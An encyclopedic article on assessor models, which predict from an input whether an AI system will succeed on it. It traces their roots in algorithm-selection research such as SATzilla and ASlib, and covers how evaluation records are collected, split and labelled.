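# Assessor models: predicting whether an AI system will succeed on a given input

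## What an assessor predicts and what it is used for

An assessor is a separate model that estimates how likely an AI system is to succeed on a particular input before the system runs. It learns from past test results. Researchers in AI evaluation proposed assessors in 2022 to supplement the average benchmark scores usually used to report what a system can do (a benchmark is a fixed collection of test questions or tasks with known answers).

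Suppose a language model answers 70% of a benchmark's questions correctly, and a user has a new question of the same general kind, say about contract law. The benchmark average gives the same 70% estimate for every such question. But the model may get nearly all the short factual questions right and very few of those that need a long calculation, so its chance of answering the contract question correctly could be 95%, or 30%. An assessor is meant to estimate the chance of success on that particular question.

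*Predictable artificial intelligence*, a 2026 article by Zhou, Casares and colleagues, illustrates the problem with six imaginary self-driving cars that have the same average performance, 62.5%. Car A's failures depend only on how winding the road is, and car B's only on fog. Two more cars respond to both conditions in a fairly simple way. For the last two, no simple rule about bends and fog separates the good journeys from the bad. Someone who has looked at the map and the weather can decide quite well when to take car A, but has little to go on except the average when deciding whether to take either of the last two.

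### Records and notation

The *subject model* is the AI system whose success the assessor estimates. An *instance* is one input together with the conditions that count as success on it. In Zhou and colleagues' terms, adding two numbers is a task, and "1+1=" and "712+123=" are two instances of it. An *evaluation record* is one row of data recording which system attempted which instance and how it scored. In *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025) write each row as a triple: a description of the instance, a description of the system, and the score to predict.

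Benchmarks generate these rows in bulk, but published averages omit most of the detail. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for assessors, gathered the results of 41 language models on the 11,383 questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. That makes about 467,000 rows, which a leaderboard would reduce to 41 numbers.

The term "assessor" and its notation come from Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022), in *Training on the Test Set*. They write an assessor as

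R̂(r | π, μ)

where μ describes the problem instance, π is the profile of the system, and r is the result. The hat marks an estimate and the vertical bar means "given", so the whole expression is the estimated distribution of results for this system on this problem. If the only results are right and wrong, the distribution comes down to one number, the probability of a right answer. If the result is a score on a continuous scale, the assessor is solving a regression problem instead, as *Beyond the high score* (2025) spells out.

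The title of the 2022 proposal plays on the best-known prohibition in machine learning. Training a system on its own test questions ruins the test, because the system can then do well by memory. Here the subject model never trains on those questions, which is exactly why its results on them are a fair sample of how it handles new material. A second model then trains on the results. (The second model needs a test too, so some of the records have to stay out of its training.)

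A *specific assessor* learns from the results of one subject model, so π is constant and can be dropped from the formula. A *generic assessor* learns from the results of many subject models, so π varies, and the assessor takes a description of the model, such as its size or family, as part of its input. In principle, it can then produce estimates for a model that contributed few records or none.

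The variable r can stand for correctness, toxicity, safety, a game score or anything else measurable after the fact. It does not stand for the answer itself, so an assessor for a chatbot estimates whether the reply will be good but does not predict its wording. The assessor also cannot use the correct answer. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo point out in *100 instances is all you need* (2024) that anyone who already had the correct answer would not need to query the model.

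Predicting whether an AI system will succeed at a task is often easier than doing the task. For example, an assessor can predict that a model will fail to multiply two twelve-digit numbers just by counting the digits. But sometimes prediction is no easier. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a classifier that should send each consumer complaint to one of five departments but sends them all to the same one. Its behaviour is completely predictable, but to predict when it will be right, an assessor would have to learn which complaints belong to that department, which is the original classification problem.

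Hernández-Orallo and colleagues objected that aggregated metrics lack detail and do not quantify the uncertainty about how a given system will behave on a new problem. They proposed that every deployed AI system should come with its own assessor. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues note that external auditors, not only developers, can build an assessor, because it is separate from the system it assesses and uses only the input and that system's characteristics.

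### Before the answer, or after it

A *verifier* also estimates whether a system has succeeded, but it takes the system's answer as an input. Zhou and colleagues call verifiers reactive predictors and assessors anticipative ones. In their notation, an anticipative predictor estimates validity from the instance, the system and the user, and a reactive predictor also uses the output, o.

Success is easier to judge once the output exists. A verifier for a coding task can run the program, while an assessor has only the request. But a verifier can't be used until the subject has run. For a long piece of reasoning, that run takes money and time. For an agent that can send emails or delete files, the run may be what the operator wanted to avoid. Pacchiardi and colleagues bar the predictors in their benchmark from using the subject's outputs, partly to save computation on hopeless instances and partly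 because a predictor that never receives the subject's text is harder to mislead with it.

A *confidence score* is the subject model's own estimate of its chance of being correct, either stated in words or derived from the probabilities it assigns to the words it writes. Getting this score also usually requires running the model. Zhou and colleagues add that a system has access only to its own training data, whereas an outside predictor can also use other systems' results on the same or similar questions. Experiments are needed to show whether the confidence score or the outside predictor predicts better.

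The line between assessors and self-assessment blurs when an assessor uses the subject model's own activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. A small predictor trained on activations is called a *probe*. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), Lugoloobi and colleagues trained linear probes on activations computed while the model read the prompt, before it generated anything, and used them to predict its success on mathematics and coding problems. Pacchiardi and colleagues allow such predictors in their benchmark, though their own baseline assessors don't use activations.

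In *Scout Before You Route*, Milios and Pal (2026) probe a separate model instead of the subject. This "scout" is a small language model with about four billion parameters that processes the prompt without generating any text. Probes on its activations predict how well each of five other candidates will do. This is an assessor in the strict sense because none of those candidates has run, even partly, when the prediction is made, although the probing technique comes from self-assessment.

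### Unusual inputs

Engineers have long used detectors that flag inputs unlike a system's training data, but these do only part of an assessor's job. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates two reasons for a classifier to decline to answer. Novelty rejection applies where the training data were sparse or absent. Ambiguity rejection applies where, as *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes it, the input lies in a region where the correct label is itself ambiguous. Detectors of unusual inputs address novelty but not ambiguity.

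A language model can succeed on an unusual input and fail on an ordinary one. A capable model will most likely get a simple sum right even if it is phrased as a line of pirate dialogue, but the same model may fail on a twelve-digit multiplication that looks like many others. Because an assessor learns from outcomes, it can learn to predict failure on such multiplications without predicting failure on a simple sum just because the phrasing is unusual.

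However, an assessor also has to extrapolate when an input is unlike anything in its records. When Pacchiardi and colleagues trained assessors on MMLU-Pro and tested them on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, the predictions got worse, especially in calibration. A detector of unusual inputs may therefore be worth having to flag where the assessor's estimates are less reliable, whether or not it also helps predict the subject's failures.

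### Forecasting a whole benchmark

Some of the best-known work on the predictability of language models concerns average scores. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) used 56,143 records from BIG-bench, a large community-built test suite. Each record lists a model family, the number of parameters, a task, the number of worked examples in the prompt, and the score on the whole task. Their best predictor accounted for more than 95% of the variation in scores on a random split of the records. The figure fell to 86% when they held out whole model families together with whole tasks.

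David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Epoch AI, 2023) predicts benchmark scores from computing power, using 36 model sizes across 11 architectures. Owen fitted S-shaped curves to the smaller models and checked them against the larger ones. Extrapolated across a tenfold increase in computing power, the curves missed the overall benchmark score by 6 percentage points on average. Individual tasks were harder to predict. The error was less than 10% for over half of them, but much larger for some of the rest.

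These results are good, but they provide almost no information about whether the model will answer the user's question on contract law correctly. A forecaster could predict every benchmark score almost perfectly with no information about individual instances, because averages are easier to predict than single outcomes. If a model has a 70% chance of success on each of 1,000 independent questions, its score will be within about three percentage points of 70% about 95% of the time, so a forecast of 70% will look excellent. But the model still has a 30% chance of failing any one of those questions, and the forecast doesn't indicate which ones it will fail.

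Aggregate predictions don't show which instances a system will get right, but Zhou and colleagues note that predictions for single instances can yield aggregate ones. For example, averaging an assessor's estimates over a benchmark gives a forecast of the system's score.

### Two ways of being right

*Calibration* is how closely an assessor's predicted probabilities match how often the subject model succeeds. If an assessor predicts an 80% chance of success on each of 100 questions and the model answers 80 correctly, the assessor is well calibrated on those questions. If the model answers only 55 correctly, the assessor is overconfident.

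*Discrimination* is how well an assessor gives higher probabilities to successes than to failures. Suppose a model answers seven of ten questions correctly, and the assessor had given 40% to each of those seven and 30% to each of the other three. Its discrimination is perfect because every success ranks above every failure, but it is poorly calibrated because all the questions it put at 40% were successes. An assessor that gives 70% to all ten is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate between them, so it gives the user no more information than the benchmark average.

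The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 71% of questions correctly across 20 benchmarks, and an assessor that used ratings of each question's demands reached an AUROC of 0.88. Pacchiardi and colleagues tested simpler assessors on a single benchmark and found that most did little better than guessing and only a few came near 0.7.

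The ratings explain some of the gap, but the test material probably explains more. On the same 20-benchmark battery, an assessor that used only averaged word vectors, a crude summary of the text, still reached 0.85 for GPT-4o. When a battery mixes easy and hard benchmarks, a predictor can raise its score just by telling the easy ones from the hard ones. Testing within one benchmark removes that advantage and is closer to the user's problem.

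### Uses

The simplest use is rejection, in which an operator declines an input, or passes it to a person, when the predicted chance of success is too low. Zhou and colleagues report that a small assessor for four versions of GPT-3, with the cut-off at 1%, avoided 46% of the failures on a data-formatting task while losing 1.5% of the correct answers. Where several models are available, a *router* can use the predictions to pick one for each query. Milios and Pal, who predict cost as well as success, reached 90% of the accuracy of deepseek-v4-flash on a set of coding problems at 49% of the cost of sending that model every query. An assessor can also be run over a large and varied set of inputs to map where a system is reliable, such as the roads and weather in which to let the self-driving car drive.

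## Earlier work: predicting how long algorithms will take

Computer scientists were predicting how a given program would perform on a given input long before anyone proposed assessors for AI systems. They mostly predicted running time, because on the problems they studied, one program could finish in a second while another took a day.

Rice (1975) set out the framework that this research still uses in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, a technical report that reached a wider readership in 1976. The framework consists of problems, features that describe them, algorithms, and measures of performance. *Algorithm Selection for Search* (2012), a survey, takes its notation from Rice. Each problem x has a list of numerical features f(x), which a selection rule S uses to pick an algorithm A. Running A on x gives a performance p(A, x), which might be the time taken or the quality of the solution.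 The aim is to find the rule S that gives the best performance over the expected problems.

Someone who knew p(A, x) for every algorithm A could pick the best one for x. An assessor estimates the same function, with an AI system in place of A and success in place of speed. But a selector S doesn't have to estimate p. For example, it could send large problems to one algorithm and small ones to another without predicting how well either will do. Researchers have built selectors both with and without such predictions.

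### Why theory was not enough

Much of this research concerns NP-complete problems, which include many scheduling and planning tasks. Many of the instances that come up in practice are easy, even though no known algorithm is fast on every input and worst-case theory suggests that the problems are impractical to solve beyond small sizes.

In *Empirical Hardness Models*, Leyton-Brown, Nudelman and Shoham give three reasons why average-case analysis did not provide the predictions they wanted. The mathematics needs assumptions that real search programs violate, such as that every decision opens the same number of branches. The analysis also tends to become intractable for complicated algorithms. When it succeeds, it gives only an average for a whole class of inputs. In their experiments on auction problems of fixed size, solution times ran from 0.01 seconds to 22 hours. An average over that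 range is little help in predicting how long a particular problem will take, just as a benchmark average is little help in predicting whether an AI system will answer a particular question correctly.

Researchers had found, for example, that the hardest randomly generated logical formulas of one standard type have about 4.26 clauses (short conditions that must all hold) per variable. With fewer clauses, a formula is usually easy to satisfy, and with many more, it is easier to show that no solution exists. They found this threshold by varying only the ratio of clauses to variables and measuring the runtime. Varying one property at a time is impractical when dozens might matter at once, as in auctions.

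### Empirical hardness models

In 2002, Leyton-Brown and colleagues proposed using machine learning to predict how long a given algorithm will take on a given instance. Such a predictor is called an empirical hardness model. A researcher can build one without knowing how the algorithm works internally. They choose the algorithm and a source of instances, list features that are quick to compute, run the algorithm on thousands of instances, and fit a regression from the features to the runtime.

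Their main case was an auction in which people bid on bundles of goods and the auctioneer must find the compatible bids that bring in the most money. The algorithm was CPLEX, a commercial optimisation program. They settled on 30 features. Many came from a graph that links any two bids that include the same good, and others from a simplified problem in which the auctioneer may accept a fraction of a bid.

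They predicted the logarithm of the runtime. Measured in seconds, predicting 10 seconds for a job that takes 0.01 seconds is about as large an error as being 10 seconds off on a ten-hour job. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the first error is 3 and the second is close to zero. Without the logarithm, the regression would mostly reduce errors on the slowest jobs and do little to reduce them on the rest.

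A model that added up weighted features predicted the runtimes of 96% of new fixed-size instances to within a factor of ten, but only 64% when the size of the auctions varied. Adding the products of pairs of features raised those figures to 98% and 93%. A factor of ten is a fairly narrow margin here because the runtimes spanned almost seven orders of magnitude. The better model's average error on the main fixed-size set was a factor of about 1.6.

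The fitted models also gave some insight into what makes an auction hard. CPLEX took longer on heavily constrained auctions, where most bids conflict, even though they leave fewer combinations to search. Leyton-Brown and colleagues suspected that the conflicts made each step of the search slower or made the program's internal estimates worse.

They also made clear that such a model describes one algorithm on one distribution of instances, with no guarantee for other algorithms or distributions. Assessors for language models have the same limitation.

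### Runs that never finish

Some runs would take weeks, so researchers stop them at a time limit. They then know only that the true runtime is longer than the limit. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Dropping these runs removes the hardest instances from the training data, and treating them as though they had finished at the limit makes those instances look easier than they are.

Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011), in *SATzilla*, used a method that Schmee and Hahn had published in 1979. The researcher first fits a model as if the stopped runs had finished at the time limit. The model then gives an expected runtime for each stopped run, given that it exceeded the limit. The researcher replaces the assumed runtimes with these estimates, refits the model, and repeats the process until the estimates settle. In the group's earlier tests, both simpler treatments did significantly worse.

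### SATzilla

The SATzilla system showed that such predictions could win competitions. It tackled propositional satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding values for the true-or-false variables in a formula that make the whole formula true, or proving that none exist. Engineers translate planning and hardware-verification problems into this form. Programs that solve SAT problems are called solvers, and different solvers do well on different formulas.

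The 2007 version had seven candidate solvers and 4,811 formulas from earlier contests. Xu and colleagues discarded the formulas that none of the seven could solve in 1,200 seconds, about a third of the total, and recorded how long each solver took on the rest. They then fitted a separate model to predict each solver's runtime. They also tried every subset of the solvers and kept the one that performed best together. Dropping a solver could help because prediction errors sometimes led to its selection when another solver would have been better.

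Given a new formula, SATzilla went through these steps:

1. It ran one or two solvers for a few seconds. In the random category, a solver named March_dl04 disposed of 47.8% of the formulas within five seconds.
2. If the formula was still unsolved, it computed 48 features. Some were simple counts, such as the number of clauses, the number of variables and the ratio between them. Others came from short test runs, of about a second each, that recorded how quickly a search got stuck or how much it improved.
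3. If the features took more than 60 seconds to compute, which happened on 19% of industrial formulas, it gave up on prediction and ran a fixed backup solver.
4. Otherwise it predicted each solver's runtime and ran the one with the lowest prediction. If that solver crashed, it ran the next best.

The runtime models used a classifier's guess about whether the formula had a solution, because runtimes are easier to predict when that is known. The guess was right for 94% of random formulas but only 70% of handmade ones.

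SATzilla won three gold medals, a silver and a bronze in the 2007 SAT Competition. In the group's own tests on a mixture of all the categories, it averaged 159 seconds per formula, including the time spent computing features, compared with 389 seconds for the best single solver.

The 2012 version dropped the runtime predictions. *SATzilla2012* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2012) describes a system with a classifier for every pair of solvers, which makes 465 pairs for 31 candidate solvers. Each classifier used 99 decision trees to predict which of its two solvers would do better on the formula, and cast a vote for that solver. The system then ran the solver with the most votes.

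An ordinary classifier treats all mistakes alike, so choosing a solver that takes 11 seconds over one that takes 10 counts as badly as choosing one that never finishes. The new classifiers weighted each mistake by how much performance was lost. This made them better suited to choosing a solver, but the system no longer estimated how any solver would do. It could pick the best of 31 solvers without indicating that all 31 were likely to fail, which an operator would need to know to reject hopeless inputs.

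The SAT Challenge's *Results* (2012) show how well the change worked. Each track had 600 formulas. SATzilla solved 531 on industrial applications, against 475 for the best single-solver entry, and 476 against 367 on hard combinatorial problems. On random formulas it lost badly, with 321 against 423 for a solver called CCASat. A selector can't do better on any one formula than the best solver in its portfolio. SATzilla still beat the previous year's gold medallist on random formulas, so it probably lost to CCASat because its portfolio, assembled from solvers that were already public, contained nothing as good.

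*Evaluating Component Solver Contributions to Algorithm Selectors* examined the 2011 version and found that the solvers that contributed most to the portfolio were often not the best overall. They used unusual strategies and solved formulas that no other solver could.

Some developers of single solvers resented losing to entries that combined their solvers. From 2013 the SAT competitions excluded entries that combined more than two solvers, though the organisers later gave such entries a separate track.

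### Scoring a selector

The usual score compares a selector with two reference points. The *single best solver* is the one with the best average results, used on every input without selection. The *virtual best solver* is an imaginary selector that always picks the right solver and spends no time deciding. A real selector should perform between the two, and its score is the share of the gap it closes.

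According to *ASlib* (Bischl, Kerschke and colleagues, 2015), the best of 35 solvers in one track of the 2014 SAT Competition solved 77% of the formulas. Picking the best solver for each formula would have raised that to 92%, a gap of 15 percentage points. A selector that solved 86%, for example, would have closed 9 of those points, or 60% of the gap.

Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff (2018), in *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017*, report the part that remains open. For a cost m such as runtime, their formula is

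(m_selector − m_virtual best) / (m_single best − m_virtual best)

so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than the single best solver. A score above 1 means the selector did harm. The cost is often the average runtime with every unfinished run counted at ten times the limit. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, one failure then costs as much as a hundred successes of 100 seconds each, which makes the score mostly a measure of avoided failures.

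The measure has a weakness when solvers make random choices. If each solver runs once per formula, some will do well by chance, and the virtual best solver's score includes those lucky runs. No selector could have predicted them, so the gap looks larger than it is. Lindauer and colleagues advised against using one set of random formulas for this reason.

### Which predictors worked

ASlib is a library of records for testing selectors. Its 2015 release had 17 datasets from six kinds of problem. Each dataset lists the features of every instance and how every algorithm did on it, and most also give the time needed to compute the features. A researcher can test a new selector by looking up results instead of running solvers. *Frugal Algorithm Selection* (2024) reports that the library had 44 datasets, some of which took more than 100 days of processor time to collect, and a few up to three years.

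Bischl and colleagues found that selection could improve performance substantially across many of these problems. The two competitions that drew on the library give a better idea of which kinds of predictor achieved this. The 2015 winner, a descendant of SATzilla called zilla, left 37% of the gap open on average. An untuned, off-the-shelf regression model for each algorithm left 43%, and a version that predicted the difference between each pair of algorithms left 40%. None of the differences between the submitted systems was statistically significant, although the tests had little power. Giving one system four times as long to tune itself barely helped. The 2017 winner used a random forest, which averages many decision trees, with default settings.

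The auction study supports the same conclusion. Letting its model combine features helped a lot, but several more elaborate regression methods then added almost nothing.

A given selector's performance did vary across types of problem. In 2015, zilla's average rank among eight entries was 1.4 on SAT problems and 6.5 on everything else. Luck also affected the rankings. The organisers reran the 2017 winner on one dataset with 1,500 different random seeds and found that its competition score had been very lucky. A typical score would have put it third.

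The dataset closest to present-day AI evaluation was one of the hardest. Selectors had to choose among 30 machine-learning algorithms for each of 105 tasks, using simple descriptions of the data. Six of the eight entries did about as well as the single best algorithm, or worse. Even a perfect selector would have improved on that algorithm by a factor of only 1.02.

*Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (Hutter, Xu and colleagues, 2012) went beyond one model per solver. It compared many runtime models on 11 algorithms and 35 sources of instances, and its own models took both the algorithm's parameter settings and the instance's features as inputs. Such a model can predict the runtime of a configuration that nobody has run, which is the idea behind a generic assessor. Tornede's doctoral thesis also described algorithms by feature vectors, which made it possible to select from an extremely large set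 of them.

### From solvers to language models

Assessors use most of the same method as runtime predictors. They also learn from stored results, use inputs that take less computation to obtain than running the system, and have to beat a simple baseline. A router for language models is an algorithm selector in Rice's sense.

Labels are harder to get for an assessor of language models. A clock measures runtime exactly, and a solver that reaches its time limit has clearly failed. SATzilla depended on this, since it could try a solver for five seconds and move on if the formula was still unsolved. A language model almost always returns an answer, and a wrong one may look just like a right one. Somebody therefore has to grade each answer before an assessor can learn from it, and the grader can be mistaken. Each record also holds less information. Two correct answers look identical in the data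 even if one question was much harder, whereas runtimes of 2 seconds and 900 seconds show that one formula was much harder than another.

Assessors also use different inputs from the earlier runtime predictors. Leyton-Brown and colleagues knew of no automatic way to construct good features, so they relied on experts to suggest them. The experts could draw on formal properties such as the ratio of clauses to variables, which means the same thing in every formula. Prompts are free text with no agreed list of things to count, so assessors often use a numerical summary of the wording as features.

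Finally, solvers change slowly enough for old records to stay useful. The 2015 and 2017 competitions both used a 2012 collection of results for 31 SAT solvers. Developers of language models often replace them within months, so an assessor trained on the results of a single model may be out of date before it has been useful enough to justify the effort of collecting its training data.

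## Collecting the records an assessor learns from

An assessor learns from a table of evaluation records, so its builder has to find or produce that table first. Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022), in *Reject Before You Run*, started from rows with four entries: the system, the number of worked examples in the prompt, the prompt itself and the score. Their subject models did small text-cleaning chores, such as extracting the year from a date. A fragment of a table like theirs, with invented entries, might look like this:

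| System | Worked examples | Instance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | Get the year from "03/04/21" | 0 |
| Model A | 2 | Get the year from "03/04/21" | 1 |
| Model B | 0 | Get the year from "03/04/21" | 1 |
| Model A | 0 | Get the domain from "ann@uni.edu" | 1 |

Trying each question with several prompts, as here, multiplies the number of rows.

The rows should also record the test conditions. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B on the same benchmark because they had used different testing software. If a builder pooled the two sets of results without a column for the software, the assessor could not account for the difference.

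### Where the records come from

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert et al., 2023), published in *Science*, calls on researchers to release every system's result on every instance, not just averages, along with each instance's labels and annotations. It gives the example of a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy but misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

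Burnell and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. Cleaning and documenting the data is work that earns little credit, and some researchers fear that others will find flaws in their systems or publish first. Burnell and colleagues suggest that funders could make releasing the data a condition of their grants.

They praised HELM, a large set of language-model benchmarks from Stanford, for already doing this. All HELM leaderboards publish every request and response, according to Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025). But the leaderboards have taken no new evaluations since June 1, 2026, according to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, though existing ones remain available. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, has archived its Open LLM Leaderboard, which had evaluated more than 11,000 models since 2023.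 The detailed results for individual models are still online, and the files checked were last updated in early 2025. Both sources are still useful for research on assessors, but neither will supply records for new models.

Two projects from 2026 gather results from many sources. Batzner and colleagues designed a common format and a public database, which by May 2026 held more than 200,000 results covering 22,235 models. Most of these are averages, and files with results on individual instances are optional. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduces OpenEval, which collects more than 10.7 million individual responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. If every model had answered every question, there would be about 71 million responses, so roughly 85% of the possible responses are missing. These gaps can mislead an assessor, since a question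 may look hard only because mostly weak models attempted it.

WILD (Wide-scale Item Level Dataset) has no such gaps. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) ran 65 models from 26 organisations on all of its 109,564 questions, producing about 7.1 million rows. The questions come from 163 tasks in 27 benchmarks and cover subjects including mathematics, coding, general knowledge and business. They used one testing framework, Inspect AI, for every run. The Open LLM Leaderboard has far more models, but Krumdick and colleagues point out that most of them are adaptations of a few base models, so they add less variety than one would expect from so many models.

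WILD's main set leaves out models built to reason at length before answering, because they cost more to run and have extra settings to control. It also records only whether an answer was right or wrong, and most of its tasks are short. Someone building an assessor for a current reasoning model or a software agent will probably have to produce new records, which can be expensive. Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate that rerunning just the evaluations in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

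Publishing questions and answers also makes it easier for developers to train on them, deliberately or not. A model that has memorised some of the questions will do better on them than on new ones, so an assessor trained on those results will overestimate how often the model succeeds on new questions. In response, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes embargoes and verified access, and argues that developers can only filter test questions out of their training data if they know about them.

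### Keeping each question on one side of the split

When the table covers several systems, shuffling the rows and setting aside, say, 30% of them as test records gives badly inflated scores.

Suppose ten systems each answer the same 1,000 questions. Half are so easy that all ten systems get them right, and half are so hard that all ten fail. The assessor is a lookup table that finds the same question in its training rows and repeats the result. If the 10,000 rows are split at random, practically every test question also appears in training with another system's result, so the lookup table is right every time and has an AUROC of 1. On questions that no system has tried before, it can only guess, and its AUROC is 0.5.

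Real systems agree less than these ten, so the inflation is smaller, but a flexible predictor can still memorise questions in much the same way. The remedy is to assign each question, with all its results, to either training or testing. In the fragment above, the three rows about the date must stay together, even though they involve two models and two prompts. Zhou and colleagues followed this rule with 26 language models and up to ten worked examples per prompt, and had 194,000 training rows and 38,000 test rows. Paraphrases and translations of a question should stay with it too, even if the benchmark lists them as separate items.

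Which records to hold out for testing depends on what the assessor is for. If it will estimate how a new model does on an old benchmark, it can legitimately use other models' results on the same questions, and the builder should hold out whole models instead of questions. Krumdick and colleagues held out ten models at a time. A user's new question has no earlier results, so a test that lets the assessor use such results is weak evidence of how well it will do on new questions.

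### Labels that change from run to run

Language models often generate text partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. In that case, an assessor should predict the model's success rate on the problem, which takes more than one run to estimate.

If the true success rate is p, the average of n independent runs has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). At p = 0.5, that is 0.22 with 5 runs and 0.07 with 50. Five runs give a rough estimate at best, because a model with a true rate of 0.5 has more than a one-in-three chance of succeeding either at most once or at least four times.

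This noise also limits how good an assessor can look. Take one that knows p exactly and predicts it, and score it by the Brier score, the squared difference between prediction and outcome. With probability p the model succeeds and the squared difference is (1−p)². With probability 1−p it fails and the squared difference is p². The expected score is

p(1−p)² + (1−p)p² = p(1−p)

which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.09 at p = 0.9. No predictor can do better on average without information about the run itself. One that predicts q instead of p has an expected score of p(1−p) + (q−p)², and only the second part is its own error.

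Two models can each answer half of a benchmark correctly when one always solves the same half and the other has a 50% chance on every question. A perfect assessor would get a Brier score of 0 on the first and 0.25 on the second, but one run per question gives the same accuracy for both. A second run would show the difference. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1−p), which is twice the lowest expected Brier score for that question. Half the rate of disagreement therefore estimates the lowest Brier score any assessor could reach.

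Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the results with the official ones. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores matched, which they considered consistent with random sampling. If sampling explains all of the disagreement and each answer is scored as either right or wrong, the lowest Brier score an assessor could expect on WikiFact is about 0.04.

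Averages over a task are less noisy, but their noise also limits how accurate predictions can be. Krumdick and colleagues score their predictions on 128 held-out questions per task. For a model with a true success rate of 50%, the score on 128 randomly drawn questions has a standard error of 4.4 percentage points, so even a forecaster who knew the true rate would miss the measured score by about 3.5 points on average.

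One way to reduce the noise is to make the model always choose its most likely next word, as Zhou and colleagues did. The records then describe the model under that setting, which may not be how people use it. Old records often don't show which setting was used. Averaged across the formats in Batzner and colleagues' database, only 23% of entries give the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words.

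With a fixed budget, most training runs are probably better used on new questions than on repeats of the same question, because fitting a predictor already averages over similar questions. Repeats are more valuable in the test set, where they help separate the assessor's errors from the subject model's randomness.

### Wrong labels

Grading can also introduce errors. Zhou and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly. This rule is simple and consistent, but it fails a correct answer that has a stray full stop. Software faults can also produce misleading scores. Batzner and colleagues found that HELM's official records for the Pythia models on one reasoning benchmark contained empty answers, all scored zero. When they ran the models themselves, the models produced text and scored low, but above zero. An assessor trained on the official records would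 mistake a technical fault for a complete lack of ability.

Random grading errors pull apparent success rates towards the middle. If a grader is wrong 5% of the time in both directions, a question the model always solves will show a 95% success rate, and one it never solves will show 5%. Systematic errors are harder to notice. If the grader rejects every correct answer that includes a unit, the assessor can learn to predict failure on questions about lengths and weights. It will still look well calibrated if the same grader marks the test set. A person has to check a sample of the answers to find the problem.

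Results from many models can help find faulty questions. Strong models should usually do better on a question than weak ones, and if they don't, the answer key may be wrong or the question ambiguous. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* correlates models' scores on each question with their total scores on all the others. Among 567 questions from MMLU, an older test of academic knowledge, one had a correlation of 0.84 across 66 models, while others were near zero or negative. A low correlation doesn't prove that the key is wrong, since the question may test an unusual skill, but it helps narrow down which questions a person should check.

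### Models that pass or fail nearly everything

A model that answers 990 of 1,000 questions correctly leaves an assessor only ten failures to learn from. After a 70/30 split, about seven of them are in the training set and three in the test set, so the test AUROC will depend heavily on luck. A model that almost always fails causes the same problem because it leaves too few successes.

When a system almost always fails or almost always succeeds, an assessor can get a good Brier score with little skill at telling its successes from its failures. In *Reject Before You Run*, a Google model with 16 million parameters succeeded about 5% of the time, and the largest GPT-3 model succeeded 69% of the time. The assessor's Brier score was 0.022 for the Google model and 0.125, which is worse, for the GPT-3 model. But its AUROC, which measures how well it separated successes from failures, was only 0.64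 for the Google model and 0.92 for the GPT-3 model.

A question that all the training models get right, or all get wrong, can be just as uninformative. Krumdick and colleagues removed these questions from training, partly because they made the statistical model unstable. Such questions become more common as models improve. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* examined 72 models from after June 2024 and found that a substantial share of 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, the harder successor to MMLU, had become very easy for them. A builder can add harder questions, or pool records from weaker models if the assessor is generic. Adding more questions of the same difficulty helps only slowly.

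### Which measure to train on

Some results have degrees of error. A model that forecasts a household's energy use can be off by a little or a lot, and its operator may care about the squared error, which penalises large misses heavily. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested whether training the assessor on a different measure and converting its predictions to squared error could work better than training it on squared error directly.

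They used ten datasets where the task was to predict a number and ten where it was to choose a category. On each dataset they trained 255 configurations of tree-based models and used the results on held-out data as the assessor's records. They divided these records by instance, for the reason given above. For each pair of measures, they trained one assessor on the target measure and another on the substitute. They compared the two by rank correlation, which measures how well an assessor orders the cases from small errors to large ones.

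In the number-prediction tasks, the best substitute was the logistic error, which rises with the size of the miss but levels off. It is 0.5 for an average miss and never exceeds 1. A miss ten times the average counts about twice as much as an average one, whereas its squared error is a hundred times as large. With boosted decision trees as the assessor, training on the logistic error gave better predictions of the squared error than training on the squared error itself, with eight more wins than losses across ten datasets. For the absolute error, there were three more wins than losses. The gains in correlation were smaller than one might expect from these counts.

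Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suspect that the largest errors are mostly unpredictable, so training an assessor on squared errors gives them too much weight. They found a similar result in classification tasks, where training on the logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, gave better predictions of two milder scores, on eight of the ten datasets for one and nine for the other.

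Keeping the direction of the error made the assessor's predictions worse, although it adds information. If a model is equally likely to be 3 too high or 3 too low, its average signed error is zero. An assessor that learns this average will predict no error, even though the model is always off by 3.

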